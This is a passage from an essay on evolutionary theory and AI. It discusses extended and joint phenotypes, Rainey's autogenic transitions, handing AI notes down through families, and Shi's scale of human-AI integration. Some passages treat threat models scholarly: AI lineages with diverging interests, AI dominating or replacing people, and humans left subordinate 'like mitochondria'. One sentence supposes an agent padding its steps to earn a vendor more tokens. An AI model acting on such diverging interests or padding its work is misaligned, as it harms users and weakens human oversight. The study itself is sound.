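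Baumard and colleagues answer the architect example by arguing that genes can encode rules for responding to surroundings. A common gut bacterium makes the enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present and glucose is not. The immune system can produce antibodies against germs that no ancestor ever met. Male bowerbirds attract females by building structures called bowers, which they decorate with up to several thousand objects, now including plastic chips, nails and rifle shells. No gene spread because it made birds collect plastic, but Baumard and colleagues still consider a bower full of plastic an extended phenotype, since selection favoured birds that used whatever attracted females. In the same way, nobody has genes for designing a cathedral or a coding agent, but people have genes for wanting status and for finding new ways to get it.

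This is a good answer to the complaint that no gene codes for a particular building, but Dawkins's condition is stricter. A plastic-filled bower can meet it if some males are genetically better at finding attractive objects and father more chicks as a result. A harness would meet it if some alleles led engineers to write better harnesses and therefore have more children. Baumard and colleagues appeal to the past instead. They argue that alleles for communicating well spread among our ancestors, and that writing is an extended phenotype of those alleles because it serves the same goal.

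That loosens the condition, because the structure no longer has to spread the alleles as long as earlier things that served the same purpose did. In this looser sense, a harness is a human extended phenotype, and so is the model inside it. But engineers at rival companies have much the same evolved goals, so the theory can explain why people build such tools but not why one harness replaced another.

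Their idea of a *joint phenotype*, which several parties with different interests shape together, is more useful for AI. Male bowerbirds steal one another's decorations and wreck rivals' bowers. When experimenters added berries to some bowers, rivals destroyed those bowers more often, and males offered free decorations don't display more than usual. A finished bower therefore depends on the neighbours as well as its owner. Baumard and colleagues describe the cathedral of Notre-Dame as a similar compromise between clergy, king, guilds and the Parisians who helped to pay for it. They explain rain-making rituals the same way, since the rituals bring no rain but do earn the specialists an income. Several parties also shape an AI agent. A customer wants the bug fixed in a few steps, while a vendor that charges by the token earns more if the agent takes many. A tester who finds a feature that doesn't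 help the user could reasonably check whether it benefits another party.

Baumard and colleagues also deny that cultural products are replicators. Some hermit crabs reshape the shells they live in, and later crabs move into the altered shells without copying anything. The researchers argue that people similarly reuse, alter or abandon what earlier generations left them, as when a cathedral built for worship becomes a tourist attraction.

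The denial applies better to cathedrals than to software. The harness text in DarwinX can be a replicator even if human evolution explains why people want good harnesses, just as silkworms have their own genes even though people breed them for silk.

### When a product becomes part of an individual

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) considers how a lineage's product could become part of the lineage. Rainey, the evolutionary biologist whose account of people and AI came up in the discussion of the termite mound, starts from the rare events in which evolution produced a new kind of individual. Genes joined into chromosomes, two ancient microbes merged into the complex cell, and single cells gave rise to animals. In each case, things that had reproduced separately became parts of something that reproduces as a whole. Biologists have mostly studied how existing lineages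 come together. Rainey calls a transition *autogenic* when the new part comes from inside the lineage.

The part must pass from parent to offspring with the rest of the composite, reliably enough that the composite itself meets Lewontin's three conditions. These are that composites differ, that the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and that the offspring resemble their parents.

A beaver and its dam do not meet these conditions. Rainey accepts that a dam can outlast its builders and influence later generations, but it usually remains part of their environment. A young beaver that leaves to start its own family takes its genes but not the dam. If it stays, it inherits the old dam, so there is still only one. A termite colony and its mound do not meet the conditions either, even if Turner is right that the mound works as a lung. A young colony may build its own mound or, as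 Baumard and colleagues note, move into one whose builders have died, but either way it does not receive a copy of its parents' mound.

Being passed on is not enough either. When a cell accidentally duplicates a gene, the spare copy can take on a new function, and the cell's descendants inherit both copies. Rainey counts this as a change within an existing individual, because the cell was already the thing that reproduced.

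Transmissible cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish began as an animal's own cells and now spread from one animal to another. The tumour cells mutate and undergo selection over many generations, so they have become a new evolving population that parasitises the species it came from. Rainey doesn't think such parasitism is inevitable. In experiments with bacteria, mutant cells that exploited a simple group could, in the right conditions, also start new groups, much as eggs and sperm start new organisms.

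The cancers show that AI could become a separate lineage even though it came from people, and that this origin would not make its interests match ours. The comparison is weaker on copying, because tumour cells divide by themselves, whereas people or their programs have to copy an AI's weights and notes.

### Three routes for people and AI

Rainey describes three ways in which people and AI might move towards such a transition. They differ in what reproduces.

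In one scenario, an AI system persists and changes but has no offspring. Rainey calls this "persistence without descent" and thinks it broadly describes today's large language models. Developers retrain them and keep the improvements, which resembles Lamarckian inheritance, and the systems persist as a kind of infrastructure. They can also change which people do well. In the extreme case, a society might let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system, and selection would then favour people who worked well with it. Rainey thinks even this would largely fall short of a new individual, because the composite of people and AI would not itself reproduce. This arrangement is close to niche construction, with the AI system in the place of the dairy herd.

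This description fits a chat service with millions of users better than AI as a whole. The harnesses in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive formed lineages, and according to Dalla Riva, whole models do too.

Such lineages are the starting point for Rainey's second route, in which AI systems reproduce, vary and evolve, and then form partnerships with people, similar to partnerships between species. The partners' interests could diverge, so each would need ways to punish a partner that cheats or to choose a better one. Rainey also expects it to be hard to say what counts as reproduction when design and evolution mix.

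Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether people should fear independent AI lineages. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want absolute central control over the reproduction of AI systems. In the summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warns of a major transition in which AI would replace or dominate people, a different outcome from Rainey's composite. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, describe present AI systems as domesticated, since companies, regulators and customers all press for obedience and helpfulness. Boudry adds that having many breeders with different tastes makes AI less likely to converge on one dominant type, just as dog breeders produced many different breeds. That is plausible where tastes differ, but the argument is weaker for traits that nearly every buyer wants, such as the ability to work for days without supervision.

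Rainey considers a third route the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. Here AI becomes something that children inherit from their parents.

### A system handed down in a family

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) describes a rule under which every person must have an AI device. When a child receives one, somebody copies onto it what the parents' device has learned. This doesn't require any change to the child's DNA. Families already do some of this when they pass on an old phone with its apps and accounts.

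Rainey's laboratory used bacteria to test whether a rule imposed from outside could create an individual. The researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two strains that differed mainly in colour, one red and one green, so that an even mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 wells closest to yellow and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new wells. The green cells grew faster and had taken over every well after 35 rounds when the researchers chose wells at random, but the mixtures survived when they chose by colour.

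At the start, the red and green cells had no special way of interacting, but the experimenters ensured that each mixture had offspring. The offspring resembled their parent poorly at first, because the share of red cells in a random sample of 100 from an even mixture is typically off by about five percentage points. Rainey expects selection to favour any mutation that ties the two strains together and makes offspring more like their parent, until the mixture no longer needs the experimenters. He calls the arrangement they provide an "ecological scaffold", a term unrelated to the software around a model.

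For families, the result depends on what exactly the child receives. The table extends Rainey's case to three possible arrangements:

| What the child receives | Do families' systems differ? | Does the child's system take after its parents' in particular? |
|---|---|---|
| The same product as everybody, with no memory | No | No |
| The same product, which learns about each user from scratch | Yes | Only as far as the child lives like its parents |
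| The same product with the parents' stored notes | Yes | Yes |

If every household buys the same product, there is no variation in the product for selection to act on. People would still differ, and those who lived best with the product might have more children, but this would be selection on people in a new environment, as when dairying favored adults who could digest milk. A product that learns about its user would vary between households, but those differences would not be inherited if each child started with an empty memory. The family would have to hand down whatever experience had made different, such as notes, settings or weights further trained on its data. The weights that the company gives everyone give no family an advantage over another, like the part of a dam's benefit that every beaver shares.

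In Rainey's account, AI also differs from other tools because it can learn. People have long handed down hammers, and hammers and their users have shaped each other. Rainey accepts that a similar rule could apply to hammers but thinks they can hardly learn from or respond to their owners.

Even the third arrangement may not be enough, because the notes must affect how many children people raise and be passed on to the next generation. By the rule for learned habits, (1 + s)(1 − u) > 1, if a fifth of young people discard their family's notes (u = 0.2), a useful kind of note would need to give its holders 25% more children (s = 0.25) just to remain as common.

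It also matters whether the notes come from one parent or both. Rainey expects one parent to work better, by analogy with mitochondria, which could harm offspring through conflict if both parents passed them on. If each child received all the notes from both parents, with no overlap, a file of sixty lines would grow to nearly 2,000 in five generations. Somebody would have to choose what to keep, and that choice could matter more than any difference in family size. Rainey worries about who would choose, since a state or a religious group could alter what parents pass to their children to serve its own ends.

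Rainey called transitions of this kind "imminently realizable" in 2023. A government could introduce the rule quickly, but selection on families would take far longer. Even if one kind of family system led to 20% more children, it would need about 50 generations to go from 1% of families to 99%, or around 1,250 years at 25 years a generation. No AI product is likely to stay recognisable for that long. People could become dependent much sooner through habit, because those who rely on a device to remember things may lose the skill within a few years, without any selection.

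Businesses that combine people and AI might become units of selection relatively quickly. Companies vary and compete, but Rainey points out that they don't ordinarily reproduce. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt attributes this to the cost of training people and transferring a company's structure. AI agents could lower that cost, because a company could copy the agents that hold its routines and knowledge into a new business and hire people to work with them. If the new businesses resembled the original and the successful ones produced more copies, selection would act on people and AI together. Employees would come and go, and Rainey expects the businesses to select, train and keep them according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

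This raises the question of which partner would be in charge. When two microbes merged into the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its own genes. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a similar division of labour suggested in an earlier article by Rainey and Michael Hochberg, in which people could provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the information hub. In the Max Planck piece, Hochberg says that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, because past transitions also cost the parts autonomy and led to more stable organisation. The organisation did become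 more stable, but that is little evidence of how the parts fared.

The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey explains how to recognise a transition but does not predict that one will happen.

### Buying is not inheriting

Human control over the copying of AI systems does not settle whether those systems reproduce. Experimenters did all the copying in Rainey's wells, and the mixtures still had offspring that selection could act on. This weakens one version of the objection that designing and buying AI systems are not forms of reproduction.

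The objection is stronger when it concerns where the copies come from. Suppose parents own version 5 of an assistant and their child buys version 9. Version 9 descends from the company's earlier versions, not from the parents' copy. Customers influence that lineage as breeders do, by buying some versions and not others, but the household only uses the product. Copying the family's notes onto version 9 would add a second line of descent, from parents to child, and only this line could make the family and its system a reproducing pair.

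### Acting as one and evolving as one

People who rely on AI every day may already feel that they work as a unit with it. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that working as a unit and becoming a new unit of selection can each happen without the other. The red and green bacteria evolved as a unit before they did anything together. A programmer and a coding agent can finish a job that neither could do alone, but they do not reproduce as a pair.

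Shi grades the integration of people with AI in five steps:

1. A person uses AI for a task and could drop it without changing their habits.
2. AI supports the person's thinking, but the person still sets the goals and judges the results.
3. The two develop stable routines in which each one's next step depends on the other's.
4. Shared records make what both do next depend on their history together.
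5. Both maintain and revise the same representations of events over time, and these guide many kinds of thinking and action.

According to Shi, the second step is common today, the third is emerging, and the fourth is possible with agents. Nobody has shown the fifth. Evidence would include a person's recollections changing the AI's record while the AI's retrieval changes what the person later remembers. Heavy use is not enough, since a navigation system can remain an outside aid even if someone can't find their way without it. The fifth step is a demanding standard for shared thinking, and a person and an agent can cause harm together well before they reach it.

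Rainey and Shi write about people and AI, but the same distinction applies inside an agent. Most of the seven tests drawn from the termite mound and Otto's notebook concern whether parts act as one. Only the last, whether the parts persist, multiply and disappear together, concerns whether they evolve as one. The coding agent's model, harness and notes act together whenever they fix a bug. To evolve together, they would have to vary and be inherited as a set. This could happen, for instance, if a company copied all three into new projects and made more copies of the sets that did best. The Darwin Gödel Machine copied whole agents in this way, but only their code varied. A company that replaces the model but keeps the notes breaks up the set, even if the parts worked well together.
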